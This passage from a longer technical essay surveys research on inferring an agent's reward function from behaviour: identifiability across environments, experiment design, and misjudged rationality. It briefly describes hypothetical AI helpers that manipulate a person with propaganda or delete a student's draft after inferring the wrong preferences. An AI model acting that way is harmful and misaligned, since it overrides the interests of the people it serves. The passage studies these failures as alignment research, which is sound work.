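The guarantee limits the size of a loss, whereas the unanimity rule allows none. A helper can still use the guarantee to show that a proposal passes the rule if the proposal's advantage is larger than the possible loss. In the kitchen, going has an advantage of 1 under k = 0. With k between −3 and 3, the changed odds can reduce this by at most 0.6, so the proposal passes. With k between −10 and 10, they can reduce it by 2, so it fails. Proposals with large benefits can therefore still pass after a small change in the environment, while those that were only slightly better than the status quo may not.

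The conditions are demanding, since the demonstrator must give every action some probability and every policy must visit every state. With imperfect data, the bound also contains a term for how suboptimal the demonstrator seems under the learned reward function. For ordinary entropy noise, the constant in this term can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee would mean little unless the learned reward function fit extremely well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their bounds cover the worst case and may not be tight. They also expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain for demonstrators without noise, unless one restricts the reward functions further.

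*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of error in its bound. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is a bias that arises when reward functions differ in ways that affect behaviour in the new environment but not in any training environment. This bias grows with the square of the limit on reward size, and more demonstrations from the same environments do not reduce it.

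Their experiments suggest that this bias can be large. In random environments with 20 states and five actions, they gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments. A reward function learned in one environment led to a loss of 0.18 when the possible training environments were uniformly diverse, and 0.24 when some differed much more than others. Copying the demonstrator's policy from one environment did better, with losses of 0.15 and 0.20. Although a copied policy does not adapt to the new dynamics, a reward function with the wrong shaping can make the agent adapt in the wrong way. Demonstrations from several well-chosen environments reduced the losses to 0.03 and 0.13.

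### Fixing a baseline

The econometricians' anchor, an action whose reward the analyst assumes is known, also determines V for use in a new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a slightly more general anchor, the average reward of a fixed policy in each state, and study how estimation errors carry over. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model or a close variant of it, and that the data cover the situations that matter in both environments.

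The obvious method first estimates the rewards in the old environment and then plans with them in the new one, so any error left in the estimates counts as real reward during planning. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. To a first approximation, this cancels the effect of a poor fit in the old environment, but not the effect of errors in its estimated dynamics.

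They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, where the two environments had different dynamics, discount factors and amounts of noise. With 2,500 episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7 at the lowest temperature tested. The error for state-action pairs fell from 5.4 to 3.2. But the resulting treatment decisions hardly improved, as their loss relative to the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

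In these tests the anchor was the option of giving no treatment. Neither method can correct a wrong anchor, and Hao and colleagues do not claim to resolve the ambiguity itself. The example of the man with the desk and the kitchen shows how much can depend on the anchor. One observer assumes that staying put is worth 0 in both rooms, and another that walking is worth 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, both reproduce his behaviour exactly and conclude that, starting in the kitchen, walking back and forth is better than staying there by 2.23. At 0.7, the first observer finds that walking back and forth is worse by 2.95, and the second that it is better by 0.74. The assistant has no record of what a walk to the kitchen is worth to him, so she cannot tell which observer is right.

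## Observing the same agent in several environments

After the firm hires more people, the assistant can watch the man again. At the old odds of meeting a colleague, it could infer from his behaviour that the trip to the kitchen was worth 1 to him, but it could not infer k, his liking for company. His chance of meeting a colleague is now 0.6, which makes the trip worth 1 + 0.2k. If he goes on 83 percent of afternoons, k is 3 and he likes company. If he goes on 60 percent, k is −3 and he prefers to be alone.

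A man who always chooses option A at a canteen doesn't show how he ranks B and C until the canteen runs out of A. The most optimistic results about narrowing the set of admissible reward functions all depend on such changes to the environment.

### Pricing every state with gambles

Amin and Singh ask how much an observer could learn about an optimal agent if she could choose any transition dynamics. Rewards depend only on the state, there are d states, and the observer sees what the agent would do in each one. Their algorithm needs only two actions.

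The method begins with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states, and in each pair she lets the agent either stay in its current state s or move to the partner state s′. If the agent stays, then R(s) ≥ R(s′), and if it moves, then R(s′) ≥ R(s). One experiment can include all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. With d states, it takes log₂ d experiments to find the best state and another log₂ d to find the worst.

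The observer then rates every other state on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). She makes the best and worst states inescapable. In any other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. If it gambles, the state is worth at most p, and if it stays, at least p. The discount factor makes no difference, because both options last forever. Suppose the states are rooms in an office, and the kitchen's true value is 0.37.

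| Experiment | Chance p of the best room | Choice in the kitchen | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.313 | Stay | 0.313 to 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.344 | Stay | 0.344 to 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.359 | Stay | 0.359 to 0.375 |

The midpoint of the last range, 0.367, is within 0.008 of the true value. The same six experiments also estimate the values of all the other rooms, since each room has its own gamble. The procedure takes 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 experiments with 16 rooms and 26 with 1,024 rooms. In general, the number of experiments grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of rooms and ε is the required accuracy.

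For the unanimity rule, this is almost as good as knowing the true reward function. The units and the zero point do not matter, and each room's value is uncertain by at most 1/64, so the estimated effect of a proposal that shifts time between rooms is off by at most 2/64. The rule therefore permits every change that raises the true average discounted reward per step by more than about 0.03 on this scale.

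### Choosing which maze to build

Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that an observer can change the environment arbitrarily. Someone studying an agent in a maze can move the walls, but she cannot make a single step take the agent from one corner to the opposite one. She can create only a limited set of environments and wants to learn as much as possible from a few of them.

The greedy method chooses one environment at a time. For each maze the observer could build next, she calculates how much of the admissible set's volume each possible response by the agent would remove, and notes the smallest amount. She builds the maze for which this minimum is largest, watches the agent, and repeats the calculation with the smaller set.

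An experiment never removes more from a small set of reward functions than from a larger set that contains it, so no experiment is informative only in combination with others. Amin and Singh use this property to prove that when experiments are chosen greedily, one at a time, each choice closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to the reduction that the best plan of n experiments can guarantee. After n ln(V/ε) greedy experiments, where V is the initial volume of the set, the gap is at most ε. For example, about 23 greedy experiments are enough to bring the gap to the best five-experiment plan down to at most 1 percent of the initial volume.

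The test of the method used a 10-by-10 grid. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The observer had to discover which squares were rewarding and that five of them were worth a tenth of the best. The error was the largest difference between the true and estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| Method | Experiments | Error |
|---|---|---|
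| Best single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Random mazes, better of two kinds | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze result is the best from 100 mazes and several settings of the rule that picks one reward function from the set. It is still very poor, since guessing 5 for every square without watching the agent would give an error of exactly 5. An error of 0.97 is almost large enough for an observer to confuse a square worth 1 with an empty one, and 0.27 is well below that. Random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because the agent kept facing the same kinds of choice.

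These errors are for one selected reward function, though, and the unanimity rule depends on the whole set. The set's volume is also only a rough guide to what the rule permits, because a small remaining set can block a change as effectively as a large one. In Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals through adaptively designed mazes while avoiding lava. The demonstrations together reveal all the goals and most of the lava, but a cautious helper would still have to avoid any square that might be lava.

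### Two environments and a noisy agent

With a noisy agent, two environments can be enough, and the observer need not design either. In one environment, the agent's choice probabilities fix the reward function except for n free numbers, the values V(s) of the n states. A second environment has its own choice probabilities and its own V, but the reward function is the same, so for every state and action

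τ ln π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = τ ln π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

With m actions, this gives nm equations for 2n unknowns. The equations can never determine V₁ and V₂ completely, because adding a constant to all rewards shifts both without changing any choice. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if this shift is all that the equations leave undetermined. They prove that the two policies then determine the reward function up to a constant, provided some reward function fits both.

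*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a computer can check. The coefficients of V₁ and V₂ form a table with nm rows and 2n columns, and its rank, the number of independent equations, must be 2n − 1. In each of 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was 35, as required. The condition extends to more agents, with one more block of columns for each.

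A change of discount factor alone can also be enough. Two reward functions explained the man's walks between his desk and the kitchen, one with V = 0 in both rooms and the other with V = 10 in the kitchen. The table shows how a man with each reward function would behave at other discount factors. The first number in each cell is his chance of going to the kitchen from his desk, and the second is his chance of staying in the kitchen.

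| Discount factor | V = 0 in both rooms | V = 10 in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% |
| 0.7 | 80%, 50% | 44%, 16% |
| 0 | 80%, 50% | 0.05%, 0.01% |

Cao and colleagues ran a similar test with 10 states, five actions and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25. From the first policy alone, their algorithm found a reward function that reproduced the behaviour but was far from the true one. With both policies, it recovered the true reward function up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

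The two environments must differ enough, however, because if they are almost the same, the equations are almost dependent, and small errors in the choice probabilities become large errors in the reward. In the example, the observer finds the difference in V between the two rooms from two logarithms of ratios of choice probabilities, then divides by 0.9 − γ₂. Suppose each logarithm is off by up to 0.1. With γ₂ = 0.5, the difference in V is off by at most 0.25, but with γ₂ = 0.89, it can be off by 10. An error that large could mislead a helper who plans at a discount factor of 0.7, where settling in the kitchen is better than never leaving the desk only if the difference is below 5.3.

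In larger problems, the singular values of the table of coefficients reveal such trouble. Each one measures how strongly the equations respond to a change in one combination of the unknowns. The smallest is always zero because the equations cannot determine the constant, so Cao and colleagues look at the second smallest. Rolland and colleagues show how large it must be to prove that the true environments satisfy the condition when the observer has only estimated the dynamics. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of at most 0.01 in each transition table (measured by the spectral norm), a value above about 0.025 is enough.

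### Fixing only what the next environment needs

Some features of a reward function stay hidden however many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. Suppose a man gets a bonus on every sunny day whatever he does. He cannot make the sun shine more often, so an observer cannot detect the bonus from his choices. For the same reason, the bonus does not affect how he should rank his policies. A helper can ignore it unless she can change how much sun he gets, for example by moving him to a sunnier town.

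The helper therefore needs less than full identification. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward functions that remain after observing the agent in two environments all give the best noisy policy in a third exactly when observing the agent in the third would rule out none of them. The helper can check this condition in advance with linear algebra, using only the dynamics and discount factors. Because Rolland and colleagues assume that agents are noisy, the remaining reward functions then also rank policies in the same order in the third environment, so the unanimity rule works there as it would if the helper knew the true reward function.

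Rolland and colleagues tried this on a grid where the wind pushes the agent in one of four directions. Observing agents in four environments with different wind patterns was enough to predict the agent's policy under any other wind pattern, and further agents added no information. In a model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity varies randomly, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed. Yet two environments with small productivity shocks were enough to predict the firm's policy in a third with much larger ones. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the data determined all three weights.

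Since the helper cares about particular environments, she can choose experiments with those in mind. Villin and colleagues first cycle through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then repeatedly observe the agent in the environment where the data so far leave the most room for a bad policy. Their method learned equally transferable reward functions from as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the methods they compared it with. Unlike a method that reduces volume, it uses no demonstrations to resolve differences that would not change what anyone should do in the available environments.

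### The last step and the choice of destinations

A known end date can replace a second environment. On the last step, the man has no future to consider, so he acts like someone with a discount factor of 0. With V = 10 in the kitchen, he goes there 80 percent of the time when the end is far away, but he would almost never go there on his last step. Watching him as the end approaches therefore lets an observer separate the value of a step from the value of what follows.

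In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) consider a noisy agent whose actions have deterministic results and who can eventually get from any state and action to any other. They show that, with a long enough horizon, the agent's behavior determines its reward function up to a constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every possible round trip.

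A worker who must alternate between early and late shifts fails this condition, since every round trip takes an even number of days. Adding 1 to the reward for every task on the early shift and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for every task on the late shift does not change what he does, because he cannot choose his shifts. If he could repeat a shift once, some round trips could take an odd number of days. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze where the mouse can stay still.

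Rewards are harder to infer when actions have random results. If every action sends the agent to a random room, an agent who prefers one room behaves exactly like an agent who is indifferent to them all. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions, assuming that each state offers as many independent actions as there are possible next states and that the observer knows the reward at the end.

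If rewards depend only on the state, one environment with no end date may be enough. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. When each action always has the same result in a given state, a noisy agent's behaviour fixes a state-only reward function up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. The agent's choices between two destinations show how their values differ, and the chains extend this comparison to all the states. A wrong assumption may be detectable here, because most policies fit no state-only reward function.

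### When the environment is another player

In a game, a player's environment includes the other players, and an observer who takes part can change it by changing her own behaviour. Say a ranger divides her time equally between an eastern and a western forest. A poacher values the west at 1 regardless of her patrols. His value for the east depends on whether she is there, and these two possibilities fit the same behaviour:

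| | East unguarded | East guarded | East on average, guarded half the time | East on average, guarded 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold poacher | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Timid poacher | 6 | −2 | 2 | −0.4 |

At a temperature of 1, both poachers go east on 73 percent of their trips when she divides her time equally. If she guards the east 80 percent of the time, the bold poacher still goes there on 60 percent of his trips and the timid one on 20 percent. She could therefore learn which kind she faces by changing her patrol for a while, but not from years of records under the equal patrol.

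In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a mixture of actions and a noisy follower who responds to it. They prove that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed mixture lets the leader keep her loss below a certain positive level with a probability above one half. They therefore vary the mixture, each time choosing the one whose response should be most informative given the data so far. The leader's loss then shrinks towards zero at close to the fastest rate any method can achieve. In a simulated anti-poaching task, this approach roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that had the advantage of observing play at an equilibrium.

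The follower in this model responds only to the leader's current mixed strategy. A real poacher who expected the rangers to learn from him could mislead them by avoiding his favourite forest for a season. The theory also covers only single-move games played repeatedly, and Bergerault and colleagues leave games with changing states as an open problem.

### How the premises can fail

All these results assume that the same reward function explains behaviour in every environment. The example of the man with the desk and the kitchen allows a partial check of this assumption. Both rooms give him the same two destinations, so his odds of going to the kitchen from the desk must be four times his odds of staying in the kitchen, whatever the discount factor. A different ratio would mean that no single reward function fits his behaviour.

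But some changes of taste pass the check. Suppose the man's true V at a discount factor of 0.9 is the same in both rooms, and he then comes to value every step that ends in the kitchen 0.5 more. The ratio is still four. An observer who compares his old behaviour at 0.9 with his new behaviour at 0.7 would conclude that V at 0.9 was 2.5 lower in the kitchen than at the desk. If the second discount factor were 0.89, she would conclude that it was 50 lower. Environments that are too similar magnify the effect of a change of taste, just as they magnify the effect of a measurement error, but very different environments may be more likely to change a person's tastes.

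Observers often cannot control the environment either. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied so little, economists could not directly observe how people behaved under a lower one. They had to estimate preferences under the existing tax and rely on their model to predict behavior under a lower one. Rolland and colleagues point out that an environment may also change by itself while the agent adapts. The observer then sees the agent in a second environment without having to intervene, but cannot choose which environment it is.

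An error in the behavioural model can spread through the whole result. If the agent in the gambling algorithm makes one mistake in the tournament, a room worth 0.8 could beat the best room, worth 1. The observer then uses the winner as the top of her scale. She values the kitchen at 0.37/0.8 = 0.46 and judges the two top rooms equally good, because the agent never accepts a gamble in the room that should have won. None of its later choices would look odd. Villin and colleagues show that when a noisy agent departs from the assumed model, for instance because the observer has the wrong temperature, the added error is proportional to how far the agent falls short of the model's optimum. An observer who does not know how rational the agent is may not find out by watching it in new environments.

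Finally, the observer learns only about states that the agent could reach or choose between. The gambles give a value for each of the office's 16 rooms, but not for a roof terrace that opens the following year. If nothing bounds the terrace's reward, then under the unanimity rule the helper cannot use any plan that changes how often the man goes there. She can avoid this by assuming, as Villin and colleagues do, that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. If light, quiet and company explain the value of every room, the 16 values may determine the three weights, which then give the terrace's value. She must then trust that he does not also care about something that no room had, such as the view.

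## When the agent's rationality is unknown or misjudged

Every admissible set so far has depended on a behavioural model, such as optimal or noisy choice. If a man who always takes dish A at the canteen picks what he likes, he likes A best, but he might also be misreading the menu or punishing himself. An observer cannot exclude any reward function without assuming something about how he chooses. If her assumption is false, she may exclude the true reward function, and a change that harms him can then count as an improvement under every reward function she keeps.

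### A planner for every reward function

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π. The planner may be rational or irrational, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, p(R) = π. To rule out limited data as a problem, they assume that she knows π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

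Their first theorem is that for every reward function and every policy π, some planner maps the reward function to π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. Less artificial planners can also make the same behavior consistent with very different tastes. Here are four explanations for why the man always takes A.

| How he chooses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
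| Takes the dish he likes best | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Takes the dish he likes least | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| Confuses A with B, and takes what he thinks is the best | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Takes A out of habit | any | any | any |

The second row, which reverses every reward in the first, is the hardest to rule out. If the canteen runs out of A, the man takes B under both explanations, since B is the next best in one and the next worst in the other. In general, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The two reversals cancel, so the pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour as (p, R) in every environment. This also holds for noisy choices, where the odds of taking a dish could fall with its reward instead of rising. Asking the man what he likes does not help, because answering is also an action, and someone who always picks what he likes least might always give the wrong answer.

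Amin and Singh's experiments could remove any ambiguity that a change of environment would reveal, but Amin and Singh assumed that the agent was optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann add unknown rationality as a source of ambiguity, and point out that watching the agent in many tasks does not necessarily resolve it.

### Every change has an opponent

Reversing the sign of every reward reverses every comparison between policies, because J(π; −R) = −J(π; R). The unanimity rule allows a change only if it scores higher under at least one admissible reward function and lower under none. If the admissible set contains the reverse of each of its members, the rule forbids every change, because a change that scores higher under one function scores lower under its reverse. For example, the colleague who brings the man his lunch could not even replace a dish he never touches with the one he always takes.

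A helper who gives up on unanimity and instead tries to minimise her greatest possible regret faces a similar problem. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy under the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and co-authors that, whatever policy she follows, her regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have.

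A short proof compares R with its reverse, −R. Let M be the greatest possible regret, which arises when someone follows π′ instead of π\* under R. A helper who follows π has a regret of J(π\*; R) − J(π; R) under R. Under −R she could have followed π′, so her regret there is at least J(π; R) − J(π′; R). The first regret and this lower bound add up to M, so her regret must be at least M/2 under either R or −R. With two dishes and rewards between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong dish can lose 2 units of reward per lunch. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and nothing she could learn by watching him would lower that limit.

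### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer might hope to dismiss the man who hates his lunch on the same grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. They then construct three explanations that are absurd but short:

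- The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing and simply behaves as it does.
- The planner is greedy, taking the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The agent wants only to do what it does.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

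We can write each of these absurd explanations by adding a few lines to any program for π. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour give us such a program, because running the planner on the reward function produces π. So each absurd explanation is at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour.

They also argue that a sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people have looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour for thousands of years without finding one, but they state the claim only as a conjecture.

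This is the weaker half of the argument. The human brain is complicated, so any program that reproduces its behaviour will be long, and the shortest might well work by representing what the person wants and what mistakes they make. The three absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, and a preference for simplicity would pick the right answer. But this objection does not help against reversed rewards. The reversed explanation only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is almost as simple, whether or not the sensible one is the simplest of all.

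Even a correct preference for simplicity would help the unanimity rule little unless it excluded some explanations. Suppose the observer keeps only explanations whose programs are below a certain length. To keep the true reward function and exclude its reverse, she would have to set the limit between the lengths of their programs, which differ by only a few symbols.

Program length also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages in which steps such as reversing a sign or running a planner take little code. This restriction seems fair, because someone would already have to know the sensible explanation to design a language that gives it a single symbol.

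They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time makes little difference, because the first absurd explanation takes hardly longer to run than π itself, and the other two can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one of the two is trivial in each absurd explanation. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an explanation that uses the first in half of the states and the second in the rest could still meet the requirement.

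### Looking inside the agent

The theorem concerns evidence from behaviour, and an observer might have other evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. Her call fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

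Her decision procedure could show whether she wants the money or Bob. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below one half, she seems to want Bob.

This works only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning. In a program, she can read the variable names and hope that they are accurate. A brain has no such names, so she has to decide what counts as a belief, a want or an error. She could instead watch Alice play when Alice knows Bob's cards. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this would work in practice for a human, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people pursue what they want.

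### Assumptions that data cannot supply

People constantly judge that others have made mistakes, and they often agree on these judgments. If a man pats his pockets, swears and walks back to his desk, his colleagues conclude that he forgot his wallet, not that he enjoys the extra walk. The theorem applies to people as well as algorithms, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation.

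They call these normative assumptions: beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Data cannot supply them, because two explanations that fit a policy make the same predictions about it, and every observation that agrees with one agrees with the other. Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. To update on the man's behaviour, an observer needs the probability of his policy given each reward function,

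P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. She cannot calculate this without P(p), the probability she gives each planner before she has seen anything. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the problem as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

The observer can't just adopt shared human judgements of rationality either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Human judgement therefore still leaves a set of possible planners, and which planners it includes depends on who is asked and when.

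A normative assumption can be quite weak and still exclude reversed rewards. Suppose the observer assumes that the agent does better than he would by choosing at random. If this is true under R, it is false under −R, so she never has to keep both. A fixed limit on how far he falls short of the maximum reward would not exclude reversed rewards, because −R meets any such limit once it is scaled down far enough.

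### Learning the mistakes from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked how few assumptions would be enough in practice. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long things take can explain this, but one who attributes it to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

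Shah et al. (2019) wanted to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This excludes many contrived planners, but it doesn't exclude one that minimises reward in every task, so the inferred rewards could still be reversed. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward function in some of the tasks.

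In the second version, a neural network first uses the tasks with known rewards to learn how the person's policy depends on the task and the reward function. The algorithm then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward function for each remaining task until the predicted policy matches the observed one. The test subjects were simulated agents that moved around a grid of good and bad locations and sometimes slipped sideways. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, some ignored distant rewards, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones.

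Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, which reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would have to combine learning with what psychologists know about human biases. Better networks could remove the loss of accuracy, but the method would still need the additional assumption.

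Later work has also often relied on a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players, where it is reasonable to assume that the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the players' choices of where to serve reveal their beliefs about their chances, and the study attributed their suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. A 2020 study of YouTube comments estimated both people's rewards and the disutility of paying attention by assuming that people traded one off against the other optimally. Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs.

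A known bias can help an observer infer the reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a hole, with one reward above the hole and another below it. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't reveal which one is. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. According to Skalse and Abate, the same study found that a wrong model of the bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

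### Unanimous and wrong

An observer whose false behavioural model excludes the true reward function may get no warning.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example that suits this problem well. A man can go home, which is worth 0, or buy a gym membership, which is worth −1. If he buys it, he can then go home or exercise, which is worth −16 and brings him a benefit of 30 at the following step. He discounts hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). Before he buys, the whole plan is worth

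−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so he would like to join and exercise. Once he has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and he would rather go home.

A constant discount factor never causes such reversals, and Skalse and Abate cite a proof that every other kind of discounting can. Research on human behaviour suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant discount factor does. But hyperbolic discounting alone does not determine what a man with these rewards will do, because that also depends on how he deals with his change of mind.

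| Type of agent | At the start | If he has a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to his original plan | Buys | Exercises |
| Naïve: expects to keep to his plan, but does not | Buys | Goes home |
| Sophisticated: foresees his change of mind | Goes home | Goes home |

Suppose an observer sees the naïve man buy a membership and go straight home, and assumes that he is an optimal agent with a constant discount factor. If going home is worth 0, his behaviour is optimal only if buying a membership is worth at least 0. Under every reward function in her set, therefore, he enjoys paying for memberships or at least does not mind. When he forgets to renew, the unanimity rule permits her to do it for him, because renewing has positive value under some admissible reward functions and negative value under none. But each renewal lowers his true reward by 1.

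The right model removes this error but not all of the ambiguity. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate show that behaviour determines the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping. An observer who knows the man's type and his discounting can predict what he will do, but she cannot always work out what would be best for him with a constant discount factor. In any environment that always ends after a limited number of steps, and where an action can affect which state comes next, some reward functions that fit his behaviour have different best policies from the true one. This holds for every constant discount factor except the ratio of his first two weights, here 1/2, and for that factor it still holds in some environments.

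She also has to decide which of his preferences to serve. Before he joins, he would welcome a reminder to exercise, but once he has joined he would not. The unanimity rule compares policies by a single J, so she must choose a discount function before she can apply it. That choice is another normative assumption, since the man acts on both preferences.

A false model can also lead the unanimity rule to permit manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can override a person's behaviour, for instance with propaganda. Suppose an assistant could run a campaign that makes the man crave only water, which is easy to provide. Under his ordinary reward function, the present arrangement earns 10 and the campaign earns −10. A twisted reward function differs only after the campaign, which it scores at 10,000. An assistant who gave the twisted function a probability of 1 percent and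 maximised expected reward would run the campaign, since its expected reward is 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 10, or about 90, compared with 10 for the present arrangement. The unanimity rule would stop her, because the campaign scores lower than the present arrangement under the ordinary function. But if she assumed that the man always acts rationally, even after the campaign, the ordinary function would no longer fit his behaviour. The twisted one would remain, and the rule would permit the campaign.

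### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which false assumptions are harmless. They call a behavioural model robust to an error if a reward function learned with the model still orders policies as the true reward function does, whatever the true one is.

The two standard noisy models, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, are robust only to a wrong temperature, which just rescales the rewards. This holds even if the true temperature depends on the reward function, as it would if people with more at stake took more care.

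Misjudging an agent's temperature can lead an observer to approve a harmful plan if the error varies between states. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee in the morning by 1, and a walk to sitting in the afternoon by 1. His temperature is 1 in the morning, when he is alert, and 3 in the afternoon, when he is tired. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 all day infers a gap of 1 for the tea but only 0.33 for the walk. Ignoring discounting, she would then approve a plan that gives him tea on one more morning but takes away his walk on two afternoons. She expects the plan to be worth 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 to him, but it is actually worth 1 − 2 = −1.

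Mistaking one noisy model for the other can be just as harmful. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between two doors, each of the three dishes behind the right door is worth 0.3 less than the one behind the left. A maximum-entropy man still takes the right door on 67 percent of days, down from 73, because of his bonus for randomness. An observer who believes he is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the lunches on the right are better. She would send him there every day, where each lunch is worth 0.3 less to him.

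The Boltzmann model can be wrong about the agent in more ways if the learned reward function only needs to identify the best policies. It then works for any agent that, in each state, takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the shape of the noise. A helper can therefore safely switch completely to the policy that her learned reward function ranks highest. A partial switch, or any other change, is not guaranteed to be safe, because its effect depends on how the worse actions compare with each other.

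The optimal model is not robust to any error, even by this looser standard. If the man takes B because he misread the menu, B is the best dish, or tied for best, under every reward function in the observer's set. The colleague could therefore bring him B every day, and that choice would be optimal under all of them.

### Misjudged odds and delays

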